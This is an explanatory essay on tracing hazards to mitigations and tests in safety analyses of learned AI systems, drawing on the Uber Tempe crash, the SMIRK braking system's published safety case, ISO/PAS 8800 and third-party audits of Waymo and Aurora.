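# Documenting and auditing safety analyses of AI systems: tracing hazards to mitigations

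## Hazards, mitigations and the links between them

A safety analysis is a written account of how a system could cause harm, how serious the harm would be and what the system's makers have done about it. Engineers have written these analyses for aircraft, railways, nuclear plants and medical devices for decades, often because a regulator required them. AI developers now write them too. Unlike most earlier machinery, their systems are learned systems, meaning that at least part of their behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules somebody wrote. Examples include chatbots and systems that recognise pedestrians in camera images.

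The record is useful to the extent that its parts connect. A reader should be able to follow any listed hazard to the design decision meant to address it, and then to a test of whether that decision worked. They should also be able to work back from a test to the hazard it concerns. Engineers call this traceability.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car belonged to the Advanced Technologies Group of the ride-hailing company Uber. Its software was a prototype, and Uber changed the parts that failed before it resumed road tests in December 2018. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates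 transport accidents, documents the crash in unusual detail.

Uber had fitted a Volvo XC90 with radar, cameras, lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) and software that did all the driving on pre-mapped roads. A human operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. Radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph, and the software classed her as a vehicle. Over the next four seconds it changed its classification repeatedly, from vehicle to "other" (an unknown object), back to vehicle, and then to bicycle. The software predicted an object's path partly from its previous positions, but discarded them whenever the classification changed. It therefore kept treating her as a new object that was either standing still or moving with the traffic in the neighbouring lane. With 1.5 seconds left, it planned to steer around her.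 At 1.2 seconds, it placed her squarely in the car's path, when it was too late to steer clear.

Even then the car did not brake hard. Uber's engineers had worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason, so they had built in a one-second pause before any emergency manoeuvre and expected the operator to take over during it. After the pause, the software could no longer avoid the collision within the braking limits the engineers had set. In that situation, the car was designed to sound a warning and slow down gradually. The operator, who had a television show streaming on her phone, looked up about a second before impact. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

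The software could recognise pedestrians, but it could assign them the goal of crossing the road only at a crosswalk. The NTSB found that the design had no "consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Uber must have known that jaywalking was common. It trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, using motorised dummies on a closed course, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered them. The fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times.

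The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risk among the contributing causes. Uber's self-driving group employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. The head of operations, who had no background in safety management, handled safety alongside other duties. The board concluded that the group had not adequately managed a risk it should have anticipated. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever its software was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere and the brakes had no way to prioritize competing commands. A few months before the crash, it had cut the crew of each car from two operators to one. Each of these decisions had a reason, but nobody was responsible for comparing them and noticing that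 they all removed protection against the same event.

### One hazard, link by link

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) follows an international standard in defining a hazard as a potential source of harm. For an engineer, it helps to phrase a hazard as a state of the system that can lead to harm. The Tempe hazard might be that the software fails to predict that a person away from a crosswalk will enter the car's path. The wording matters because "the car hits a pedestrian" describes the accident, which gives a designer nothing to work on, and "the lidar misreads a bicycle" describes only one of several causes. Teams find hazards through experience, studies of past accidents and systematic methods. For example, they use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to go through the ways each part can fail, and system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to look for unsafe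 control actions among people, software and organisations.

The next link is a risk rating, which combines the severity of a harm with its probability. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Hazard Log Template* has columns for both, and for whether the resulting risk is tolerable. Severity runs from 1, a nuisance of little consequence, to 5, which covers deaths and destroyed equipment. The Tempe hazard is plainly a 5, but its estimated likelihood depends on the evidence used. Crash records for that stretch of road listed no injured pedestrians in ten years, which suggests a low probability. But when the city counted for a day at the investigators' request, it found 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists along about 500 feet of road without a sidewalk, though a nearby concert probably raised the number. The count is the better guide for a driving system, because the clean record had depended on human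 drivers, who slow down for people wherever they cross.

Engineers derive a safety requirement from the rated hazard. This is a checkable statement of what the system must do or avoid so that the hazard stays acceptable. The NTSB's figures are enough to derive one. Uber's software could brake at no more than 7 metres per second squared, and could increase its braking by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. At 45 mph, or 20.1 metres per second, the car would take 1.4 seconds to reach full braking and cover about 26 metres in that time. It would need another 16 or 17 metres to stop, for a total of about 42 metres, which a car travelling at 45 mph covers in 2.1 seconds. A usable requirement would be that on any mapped street, at speeds up to 45 mph, by day or night, the software must predict that a person will enter the car's path at least 2.1 seconds before the car would reach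 that person. A cautious team would require more time. In Tempe, the software made this prediction only 1.2 seconds before the car would reach the person.

For a learned system, the requirement must be accompanied by a data requirement, which conventional software mostly does not need. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, holds that designers must state how much training data each learned component needs and along which dimensions those data must vary. In this case, the data must show people crossing mid-block in daylight and in the dark, in pale and in dark clothing, at different angles and speeds, and walking beside bicycles, prams and shopping trolleys, with a minimum number of examples for each. Someone pushing a bicycle resembles neither the usual pedestrian nor the usual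 cyclist, and a dataset collected without that case in mind may contain very few examples. The study also calls for a separate team to write the requirements for the test data, so that one team's oversight does not affect both the training and test sets. Some methods, including AMLAS, a procedure for arguing that a learned component is safe, link safety requirements to data requirements from the start.

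A mitigation is anything that makes a hazard less likely or less harmful, whether in design, training, deployment or use. Safety engineers try to eliminate a hazard first and reduce its risk only if they can't, as Feakins and colleagues explain. After the crash, Uber changed both its software and its procedures. The new software could assign any pedestrian the goal of crossing mid-block, and it kept an object's history when its classification changed. It no longer paused before emergency braking, and it braked hard even when braking could only make a collision less severe. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on. Uber put a second operator back in the car, and a camera system sounded a chime when the operator at the wheel looked away for several seconds. Uber also cut the top test speed from 45 to 25 mph, which leaves more time to react and makes any impact less severe.

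Each mitigation then needs a test. Before the crash, Uber relied mainly on an attentive operator, backed by a ban on phones and a camera pointed at the driver's seat. The company caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule in the roughly ten months to February 2018. But supervisors seldom looked at the footage, and investigators found no sign that anyone had checked this operator's, so Uber had very little evidence that the mitigation worked. Later tests of other mitigations produced better evidence. Volvo simulated 20 variants of the pedestrian's movements and found that its factory braking would have avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors performed ideally. Uber replayed the crash with its September 2018 software, which recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds ahead and braked in time. That is well above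 the 2.1 seconds calculated earlier, but the replay covered only one pedestrian on one road.

Engineers divide testing into verification, which checks whether the system meets its specification, and validation, which checks whether it suits its purpose. The distinction matters in the Uber crash because the car was following its design exactly when it did not brake hard, so its emergency logic would have passed a verification test.

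The last link is monitoring after release or, in Tempe, after road tests began. Operators there could tag the car's odd behaviour on a tablet, and they constantly encountered jaywalkers. These encounters changed the training of operators but not the design of the software. The National Academies call the missing process an "outer loop", in which engineers detect what is new in the field, gather data on it, retrain the system and adapt the rest of the design. In the hazard record, an event on the road should open a new entry or reopen an old one.

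### The log, the safety case and the audit

A hazard log is a running record of the links between hazards and mitigations. The UK Ministry of Defence's *SMP11. Hazard Log* (2022) describes one in some detail. Each hazard has a unique reference, a description, a severity, an estimated probability, and either the action taken to reduce the risk or a justification for taking none. The log has many-to-many links from hazards to accidents and controls, since one control may address several hazards and one hazard may need several controls. It separates controls already in place from those still planned. Each control has an owner, such as the contractor for a design change or the training authority for a new lesson, but a hazard has no single owner. A hazard stays open until someone confirms that every mitigation is complete. The log must cover conceivable events as well as past ones, and it must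 be available to the safety auditor.

Two of the ministry's rules are especially relevant to anyone who keeps such a log in a spreadsheet: only one administrator may edit it, and nobody may delete a hazard. An entry that no longer applies is closed but stays in the log, marked, for instance, "not considered credible", with the reason beside it.

Some risk always remains. In British practice, this residual risk is acceptable once it is "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A named person must also accept it.

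A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Much of its material comes from the log, which is a list, but a safety case must also include a persuasive argument for why the mitigations and tests together justify letting the system operate. Feakins and colleagues date the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. They insist that a safety case should grow with the system from the start of development to its retirement, rather than be written at the end to justify release.

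An auditor is a person or body, independent of the team that wrote the record, that checks the record against evidence or a standard. Audits vary widely in depth, and treating them as all the same causes much confusion.

An auditor might check only that a document exists and has all its parts. From 2017, the US road-safety regulator invited developers of automated vehicles to submit safety self-assessments under twelve headings. By the time of the NTSB's report, 16 developers had submitted one, while 62 held permits to test in California. The regulator published no evaluation of the assessments, so the public could learn only that a given company had submitted one.

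An auditor may go further and compare the claims with the evidence. An auditor checking the claim that operators do not use phones would have asked Uber for its records of spot checks and discovered that the company could not document how often it made them.

Judging whether the system is safe is harder than comparing the record's claims with the evidence. It requires checking whether the hazards are the right ones, whether the requirements are strict enough and whether the tests resemble real use, and it may require new tests. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing centre, ran new tests after the Tempe crash. It rebuilt the scene on a closed course, with a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle, and found that a standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed markedly before reaching it. A record that contains only true statements can pass the comparison with the evidence and still fail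 this fuller review if it omits the worst hazard.

Audits have tended to be shallow. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) quotes a former railway inspector who told the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash in London that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and rarely asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

Haddon-Cave, an English judge, had found a worse form of the problem in his inquiry into the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, after leaking fuel met a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The inquiry found that the Nimrod's safety case had taken nearly four years to write and had cost more than £400,000, according to figures quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. It also found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod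 was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. The crews and engineers at its base had no part in the document, and few of them knew it existed. Haddon-Cave called the result "paper safety". Feakins and colleagues use the same term for safety cases that merely confirm a conclusion already reached, and the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* describes a "Paperwork Culture" in which staff spend their time on elaborate arguments for safety and little of it on making the system safe.

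There is less agreement about how to fix this. Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable, but he wants them to be shorter, written in-house with the people who operate the equipment, and renamed "risk cases" so that nobody starts by assuming the system is safe. According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence and others reviewed risk cases and rejected them. Haddon-Cave also takes a more modest suggestion from two safety engineers at the University of York, which is that the author should argue that "the risks are controlled" rather than that the system is safe, and should list where work remains. This is easy to do whatever the document is called.

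### Counting the links

Because a hazard log has a regular structure, one can measure how complete its links are. In an invented example, a team has listed 12 hazards. Nine of them have a mitigation, and for seven of those nine the team has test evidence that the mitigation works. Forward coverage, the share of hazards that a reader can trace to evidence, is 7 out of 12, or 58%. The team has also run 20 tests and recorded which hazard the test concerns for 14 of them. Backward coverage, the share of tests that a reader can trace to a hazard, is 14 out of 20, or 70%.

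The gaps are more informative than the percentages. Three hazards have no mitigation, so engineering work remains. Two have a mitigation that nobody has tested, and Uber's ban on phones would have fallen into this category. The six tests with no linked hazard may be left over from an earlier design, or they may address a concern that an engineer never logged, so it is worth asking about them before removing them.

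A coverage percentage also gives every hazard equal weight. Haddon-Cave reports that 40% of the risks in the Nimrod safety case were not closed off or properly mitigated. Coverage was therefore 60%, about the same as in the invented example, but the risk that destroyed the aircraft was among the other 40%. A team that reports coverage would do better to report it separately for each level of severity.

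A team can raise its forward coverage without doing any engineering. If the team in the example strikes out its three unmitigated hazards as far-fetched, coverage rises from 58% to 78% (7 out of 9). The ministry bans deleting entries, so an auditor can still read the closed hazards and the reasons given for closing them.

Suppose the team reaches 100% in both directions, so that all 12 hazards have tested mitigations and all 20 tests trace to a hazard. This is a real achievement, but both fractions count only what the team wrote down. If it overlooked *U* further hazards, true forward coverage is 12/(12 + *U*), and more work on the 12 will not reveal *U*. A log for the Uber car could have covered pedestrians at crosswalks, cyclists in their lane, and vehicles braking ahead or cutting in, each with a mitigation and a good test. It would have scored 100%, and the car would still have hit the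 woman in Tempe.

Evidence about *U* has to come from outside the log. The National Academies propose that several teams write requirements independently and then compare them, treating close agreement as a sign that the requirements are valid. Teams can compare lists of hazards in the same way. If two teams each find 12 hazards but share only five, both lists are probably far from complete, whereas sharing 11 would be some evidence that few are missing. Agreement is weaker evidence when the teams have the same training and habits, so there is reason to include people who work with the system every day. Uber's operators, for example, could have named the missing hazard. The other source of evidence is incidents that fit no existing entry, but these can cause serious harm.

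### Why learning weakens the chain

Everything so far applies equally to lifts, signalling systems and neural networks. Some of what failed in Tempe was also conventional. The rule that discarded an object's history and the one-second pause were both design decisions, and a reviewer could have identified either. Learned components are harder to trace, for several reasons.

In conventional software, an engineer can point to the lines of code that implement a requirement, and when those lines change, the engineer knows to check the requirement again. A trained network's behaviour comes instead from a very large number of numerical parameters set during training, and no identifiable group of them implements a requirement such as "recognise people who push bicycles". The National Academies count requirements tracing among the traditional methods that may not suffice for learned components. They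 add that the difficulty starts earlier, because nobody knows how to write a precise specification for something like the presence of a car in an image.

For a learned component, the training data takes the place of the specification. This specification is always incomplete, because no one can collect every combination of inputs. For inputs that fall between the examples, engineers have to assume that similar inputs will produce similar outputs. The data may also specify something that nobody intended. The National Academies cite a system for telling bears from dogs that turned out to rely on snow in the background. In a hazard log, "trained on 10,000 images of bears" would have looked like a sound entry. Wrong labels and imbalanced data do similar harm. Imbalance matters because dangerous cases are often rare, and training for a low average error tends to sacrifice accuracy on rare cases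 for accuracy on common ones.

Large neural networks can be mathematically proved to meet their specifications only for narrow properties, so verification has to rest on testing, which yields error rates. Showing that an error rate is low takes many trials. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance at 5% gives, approximately, *p* = 3/*n*. A team that stages 300 crossings and sees no failure can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, only that the system fails in fewer than 1% of such crossings. To claim a rate below one in 100,000 with the same confidence, it would need 300,000 trials without a failure.

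This makes Uber's 50,000 trips along the Tempe route look less reassuring. The company's records of 37 earlier crashes and incidents include no collision with a pedestrian. Taken at face value, 50,000 trips without such a collision would support a rate below about one in 17,000 trips. Even that is generous, because the software kept changing and the record covers the software together with a human who could step in.

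The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble what the system will meet later, which can be only partly checked before deployment. For example, a self-driving car should notice when it faces something unlike anything in its training data. Engineers test this ability by holding back some unfamiliar objects until the end. As the National Academies acknowledge, they can only assume that those objects are typical of the unfamiliar things the car will encounter later.

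The outer loop requires engineers to retrain the model when they find something new, but a test result applies only to the version they tested. New data on electric scooters can change parameters the model also uses to recognise wheelchairs, and nothing in the code will show this. In the invented example, suppose that five of the seven tested mitigations depend on the learned component. After retraining, only two of the 12 hazards have current evidence, and forward coverage falls from 58% to 17% until someone reruns the tests. A log that does not record the model version beside each result will still show 58%.

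General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, may not follow the usual order of hazard, mitigation and test. The designers of a braking system know what it is for, so they can list hazards before they build it. A language model may acquire abilities during training that its developers did not specify and discover only afterwards, through tests or through users. Testing may then reveal a hazard in a model that already exists, and developers add the mitigation afterwards. Feakins and colleagues object to safety cases that start this late, though they think it is still unclear which hazardous events the developers of the most capable models ought to identify. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not because the test aircraft stayed in the air. They would have AI developers record hazards and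 decisions from before training begins, including the choice of training data and model architecture. These records would restore some of the missing links, but they cannot include abilities that no one foresaw, so the log has to stay open to new hazards for as long as the model is in use.

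## A pedestrian braking system with a published safety case

Companies seldom publish the complete safety case for a learned system, so outsiders can rarely check one from end to end. An exception is SMIRK, an automatic emergency braking system for pedestrians that the Swedish research institute RISE and several engineering firms built as a demonstration. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents the system's complete safety case, and the project also released the software and about 185 GB of data. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and its developers warn against using it in a real car.

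SMIRK has a radar and a camera. When the radar finds an object that the car will hit in less than four seconds, the software passes the latest camera image to a detector, a neural network that draws a box around any pedestrian it finds. If it finds one, a guard called a safety cage checks whether the image resembles the training data. A few hand-coded rules then check that the result is physically plausible, for instance that the pedestrian is not floating above the ground. If the image passes these checks, the car brakes at full force.

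The team kept the operating conditions simple so that it could finish the safety case. SMIRK has to work only on a country road on a clear day, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright. Even so, the case consists of 34 items, including specifications, datasets, logs and test reports.

### AMLAS, the method behind the case

The list of 34 items comes from AMLAS, a method for arguing that a learned component is safe enough for its role in a larger system. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages.

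| Stage | What the developers do | What they produce |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decide which of the system's safety requirements the learned component must meet | Safety requirements allocated to the component |
| 2. Requirements | Translate these into measurable requirements on the model | Model safety requirements; results of validating them |
| 3. Data | Specify what the data must contain, then collect and check them | Data requirements and a report justifying them; development, internal test and verification data; a log of data decisions; validation results |
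| 4. Learning | Train candidate models and choose one | The model; a development log; internal test results |
| 5. Verification | Test the chosen model independently, on data its developers have not seen | Verification results; a log of the tests and the reasons for them |
| 6. Deployment | Put the model into the system and test the whole | A log of erroneous behaviour; integration test results |

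Each stage also ends with a written argument that its evidence is good enough, and together these arguments form the safety case for the component.

The first two stages connect hazards to the model. In Stage 1, engineers work out which wrong outputs of the learned component could contribute to each hazard, and they write a requirement that would still make sense if the component contained no machine learning. In the example from Hawkins and colleagues, when a car is 50 metres from a crossing, the component must identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing "in their correct position". Stage 2 makes that phrase measurable by requiring the box that the model draws around a pedestrian to contain the whole person and be no more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would. Stage 2 must produce requirements on performance, meaning how often the model is right, and on robustness,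 meaning the range of conditions in which it has to stay right. Experts then review the translated requirements, or engineers simulate a system that meets them, to check that they still serve the purpose of the original requirement.

Written requirements tend to leave out some of what people implicitly want from a component. Hawkins and colleagues call this difference the "semantic gap". It is wide for learned components because they take over perception and judgement from people, who never needed a written definition of a pedestrian.

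AMLAS also depends on work done before it begins. Its argument explicitly assumes that the requirements allocated in Stage 1 are correct, which the safety case for the whole vehicle must show. Developers must report any new failure modes they find in the model so that the system's safety engineers can revise their analysis. If they find none, a hazard missing from the original analysis can go unnoticed through all six stages.

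### Ghost braking, from the workshop to the test results

The SMIRK team held a hazard workshop with all the partner organisations and identified two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, or it might brake hard for something that is not a pedestrian, which the team calls ghost braking. The team rated a missed pedestrian as more severe but noted that the driver can still brake. Ghost braking can also kill, and the driver cannot counteract it.

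SMIRK must brake "if and only if" a collision with a pedestrian is imminent, a system requirement that covers both hazards. The team derived from the "only if" a requirement that the learned component reject false positives that do not resemble the training data. This is narrower than the hazard, because braking for a life-size advertising figure beside the road would also be ghost braking, even though the figure resembles the pedestrians in the training data. The project's research goal may have influenced the wording, since Borg and colleagues describe the guard against unfamiliar inputs as the project's primary contribution. A broader numerical requirement allows the component at most one false detection per 1,000 images for objects within 80 metres.

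The team next wrote 20 requirements on the data and made a matrix linking them to the requirements on the model. The two data requirements that matter most for ghost braking are that objects other than pedestrians must be of a kind that can appear on SMIRK's roads, and that the data must contain negative as well as positive examples. The matrix has no column for the requirement on negative examples, so readers cannot use it to trace ghost braking to the data that would teach a detector what is not a pedestrian. Borg and colleagues say they included this requirement mainly to match earlier work and to preempt questions from safety assessors.

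The simulator generated all the images. Eight animated people each walked or ran through 616 scenes that differed in speed, direction and distance, while five geometric shapes each crossed the road in 20 scenes. The evidence on missed pedestrians therefore comes from 4,928 scenes and the evidence on ghost braking from 100. The team trained the detector on a casually dressed man, a woman in business-casual clothes, a businessman and a cylinder. They kept a businesswoman, a child, a male construction worker, a cube and a pyramid for the final verification, and used the other people and shapes for internal tests.

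The detector gives each box a confidence score, and the team set the cut-off at 0.448 so that false detections stayed within the 0.1% limit on development data. The detector exceeded that limit on objects it had not seen, with a false detection rate of 0.42% in the internal tests and 0.21% on the verification data. In the internal tests, cones caused about twice as many false detections as spheres.

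The guard is meant to catch these cases. It is an autoencoder, a second neural network that compresses the contents of the detector's box by about 97% and then rebuilds them. It learned to do this on the training images, so it should be worse at rebuilding things unlike those it was trained on. If the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold, SMIRK treats the object as an anomaly and does not brake. Once the guard rejects an object, that object stays rejected, whatever later images show. The team switched the guard off for objects closer than 10 metres because it could not reliably tell pedestrians from cylinders at that range.

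Engineers from a partner company that had taken no part in developing the model led the verification. Their main results were as follows.

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with a correctly located pedestrian, within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians per image, within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image, within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
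| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% as written | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The guard rejected every cube and pyramid. The 23 false detections that remained within 80 metres were all pedestrians with poorly fitting bounding boxes, so braking would have been the right response. In full simulations of the car, SMIRK did not brake for any shape in 13 scenarios, or when the team randomly varied the scenarios' numerical settings by up to 10%.

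### What the guard did to the other hazard

The guard also rejected 2,762 images in which the detector had correctly found a pedestrian. All of these pedestrians were within 50 metres of the car, so the number of misses at that range rose from 165 to 2,927. Uber's engineers had faced a similar choice when they suppressed hard braking to avoid false alarms. The overall miss rate is 3.2%, still well under the 7% limit, and Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements.

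The average hides a large difference between the three people in the verification data. Borg and colleagues report results separately for men, women and children, and the construction worker is the only man. Of the 2,762 images the guard rejected, 2,546 show him, 203 show the child and 13 show the businesswoman. Each person appears in roughly 29,000 of the images within 50 metres, so the guard alone made SMIRK miss about 9% of the images of the construction worker at that range. This exceeds the team's 7% limit, and the team also requires the component to identify pedestrians whatever they look like.

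The guard probably did what its designers intended. It had learned from three people in ordinary clothes, so somebody dressed for roadwork looked unfamiliar. But road workers are among the people a driver is most likely to meet standing on a country road. The traceability matrix may help explain this gap. It links the guard's requirement to data requirements on the balance of genders and ages, but not to the requirement that the data include every type of pedestrian expected on the road, which the team had defined to include road workers. The full dataset meets that requirement, but the training portion does not.

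The safety case does not highlight this. Borg and colleagues describe children as the most troublesome group, which is true of the detector at long range. Their log of erroneous behaviour covers distant children, partly hidden pedestrians and the guard's unreliability at close range, but not the construction worker. The full simulations did not expose the problem either. Four of their 25 pedestrian scenarios included the worker, and SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all four.

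The last row of the table contains another discrepancy. The specification requires that in 99% of five-image sequences, SMIRK miss the pedestrian no more than once, so at most 1% of sequences may fail. The results tables use a limit of 3%. With the guard on, 2.3% of sequences fail, which is within the 3% limit but exceeds the 1% allowed by the specification.

The requirement on sequences is important because misses matter most when they occur close together. SMIRK examines at least ten images a second, and its misses are not independent, because consecutive images show the same person in the same clothes. If they were independent, even a 7% miss rate would give only about a two-in-a-million chance of missing a pedestrian five times in a row (0.07^5). With the guard on, SMIRK missed about 2% of pedestrian images within 80 metres. Independent misses at that rate would produce two or more misses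 in about 0.4% of five-image sequences, but the observed figure is about six times higher.

### Where judgement fills the gaps

Several links in the SMIRK case are strong. A car travelling at 70 km/h covers 78 metres in four seconds, so the 80-metre range in the performance requirements agrees with the four-second trigger. The team also checked the trigger against braking distances. Reviewers from the partner organisations inspected the requirements individually before comparing notes, and added two robustness requirements, on pedestrians' size and appearance. They used the overlap between their findings to estimate how much work remained.

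The numerical limits have weaker support. The 93% figure comes from an example performance requirement in AMLAS. Borg and colleagues report that they validated it for SMIRK in a feasibility study and later in system tests. This shows that the figure is achievable and that the system works reasonably well when it meets it, but not that 93% is safe enough. That would require an argument based on how many people the car will meet and how many collisions society will accept. The 0.1% limit on false detections was also inspired by earlier research.

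The 0.1% limit also depends on the mix of images. About 96% of the verification images within 80 metres contain a pedestrian, and the false detection rate is calculated over all of them, with or without a pedestrian. The guard's results imply that about 300 of the detector's 330 false detections at that range were shapes. Only 5,880 images had no pedestrian, so the detector alone raised a false alarm on about 5% of those. On a road where the radar mostly picks up objects other than people, the same detector would have a much higher rate of false detections per image.

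The decision to rely on simulation is the largest judgement in the safety case. SMIRK's simulated world contains only what the team scripted, and the only objects the car could mistake for a pedestrian were five plain shapes. Rejecting all of these shapes is weak evidence that SMIRK would reject deer, dustbins or road signs. The radar data are also simplified, with one signature for all the people and another for all the shapes. Borg and colleagues acknowledge both limits and say that how to specify negative examples for simulated data is an open question.

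The team also counted two collisions among the 25 pedestrian scenarios as passes, because the requirement is that SMIRK starts to brake, and it did so at once in both. In one of them, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and the car was still travelling at 15.99 metres per second when it hit her. Full braking at 7 metres per second squared from that distance would have cut the impact speed to about 6 metres per second. Brakes take a moment to respond, but an assessor would still want to know why the car had hardly slowed.

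### What ISO/PAS 8800 requires

No standard for AI in road vehicles was finished when the SMIRK team did its work. ISO (2024), the international standards organisation, has since published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in the safety-related systems of mass-produced road vehicles. In January 2025, the British standards body BSI published *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* by Hawkins (2025), one of the creators of AMLAS. It applies the specification to a camera system that recognises traffic signs.

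Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers must trace each AI safety requirement to its origin, which may be a safety requirement on the system, an assumption, a critical scenario or a known cause of errors in the model. They must also give reasons to believe that the requirement will achieve the safety requirement above it or prevent or mitigate the error. A link in a traceability matrix does not provide this justification. For example, SMIRK's 93% requirement traces to the hazard of missing a pedestrian, but an 83% requirement would have the same link.

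Developers must also trace their data requirements to the AI safety requirements and give every test of an AI component a pass or fail criterion. If the AI system fails a requirement, or meets it for only some of the inputs it may receive, they must report this to the people designing the larger system. SMIRK's guard does not work within 10 metres, which is the kind of limitation they would have to report.

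In the worked case, Hawkins begins with the number of stop signs a vehicle may miss per 1,000 miles. From this and the number of signs a vehicle is likely to pass, engineers calculate the acceptable chance of missing any one sign. They then consider how many images of each sign the camera will take, how many detections the vehicle needs before it acts, and the distance it needs to stop without harsh braking. This gives a requirement to detect a stop sign in 95% of images taken within 80 metres of it. They also limit false detections and require each sign to be located within 1.2 metres of its true position. This derivation goes a step further than SMIRK's because it starts from a rate of failure on the road, but Hawkins does not give the acceptable number of missed signs.

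The next link is weaker. Hawkins combines the three requirements into one requirement on the model, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score summarises how many signs a detector finds and how many of its detections are correct, counting a detection as correct only if its box overlaps the true one closely enough. Suppose all the test images were taken within 80 metres of a stop sign, and a detector finds the sign in 92% of them, draws every box well and never raises a false alarm. Its average precision is 0.92, so it passes, even though it misses the sign in 8% of images and the requirement it is supposed to satisfy allows only 5%. Hawkins recognises that developers must justify the 0.90 and describes part of what that would involve, but the worked case does not include the calculation.

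The data raises similar questions. The vehicle is for British roads, but the roughly 52,000 images come from Germany. The developers remove signs that Britain does not use, but this does not add the British signs that Germany lacks. They have too few images of heavy rain, so they add synthetic ones, some made with generative AI. In the robustness tests, the chosen model scores above 0.90 until artificial haze reaches a level of 0.5, but someone still has to decide how thick a real fog that level represents. ISO/PAS 8800 leaves these questions to the developers but requires them to write down their answers, which an auditor can then dispute.

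The specification is likely to change. ISO marked it for revision in February 2026, and in June work began on a technical report that DIN, the German standards body, lists as *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*.

### Independent audits of driving safety cases

Anyone can check the arithmetic in SMIRK's safety case because its makers published it. But Borg and colleagues largely removed the record of which industrial partner had contributed what, because they found the partners highly reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability. Developers with vehicles on public roads face much more liability, and they tend to publish descriptions of their safety cases and hire auditors to examine what they don't publish.

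In November 2025 the robotaxi company Waymo announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had audited its safety case programme. According to Waymo (2025), the auditors reviewed its policies for writing claims, identifying evidence and managing the whole process, and interviewed staff to check that they followed them. TÜV SÜD found that the programme followed all the guidance in a best-practice document from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, and met ISO 15026-2, an international standard for assurance cases. A parallel audit covered the staff who advise the cars remotely in unusual situations, and included a site visit lasting several days.

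The audit covered how Waymo manages its safety case. In its announcement, Waymo mentions no tests of the driving software and no judgement on whether any particular claim in the case is true. Waymo (2025) had earlier published the twelve acceptance criteria it uses to decide whether its driving system is ready for the road, but the company does not say in the announcement that the auditors checked any release against them.

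TÜV SÜD had gone further the year before in a narrower review of Waymo's work with police and fire crews. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Leads the Way Again with 1st First Responder Program* (2024) reports that the auditor took part in tests on a closed course. These tests gave it evidence from the vehicle itself about the car's ability to recognise an officer's instructions and to handle an active accident scene.

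In 2026, the driverless truck company Aurora commissioned Edge Case, an engineering firm that specialises in the safety of autonomous systems, to audit its safety case. According to Truck News' *Third-party audit endorses Aurora’s autonomous trucking safety case*, Edge Case spent three months examining the overall structure of the argument and a representative sample of the evidence. It compared them with US government guidance and several standards, including UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles that is built around the safety case. Edge Case judged the case "well-structured, substantively aligned with industry best practices, and actively maintained".

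The kind of evidence sampled partly determines which problems the audit can find. Aurora distinguishes product evidence, such as specifications and test results, from process evidence, which shows that people produced those results with enough rigour and independence. An auditor who samples product evidence can find a test that does not support its claim. Sample size also matters, but Truck News does not report it. An auditor who picks a tenth of the evidence at random has a one in ten chance of picking any given defective item.

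Auditors also differ in how independent they are. Aurora itself retained Edge Case, according to a company statement carried by Business Wire. Aurora's chief executive sits on Edge Case's board, but the companies say he had no part in selecting the project or in reviewing or influencing the findings. Waymo reports no such tie to its auditor, but the best practices the auditor applied come from the industry. In Waymo (2024), the company's head of safety best practices said that Waymo had spent years informing those practices.

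SMIRK illustrates what each kind of audit might catch. It would probably have done well in an audit of its processes, since the team followed a recognised method, produced all 34 items and kept verification separate from development. An auditor who compared a sample of test results with the specification might have noticed that a limit of 1% had become 3%. The auditor would have found the construction worker only by breaking down the results by type of pedestrian and asking what the guard had learned to classify as normal.

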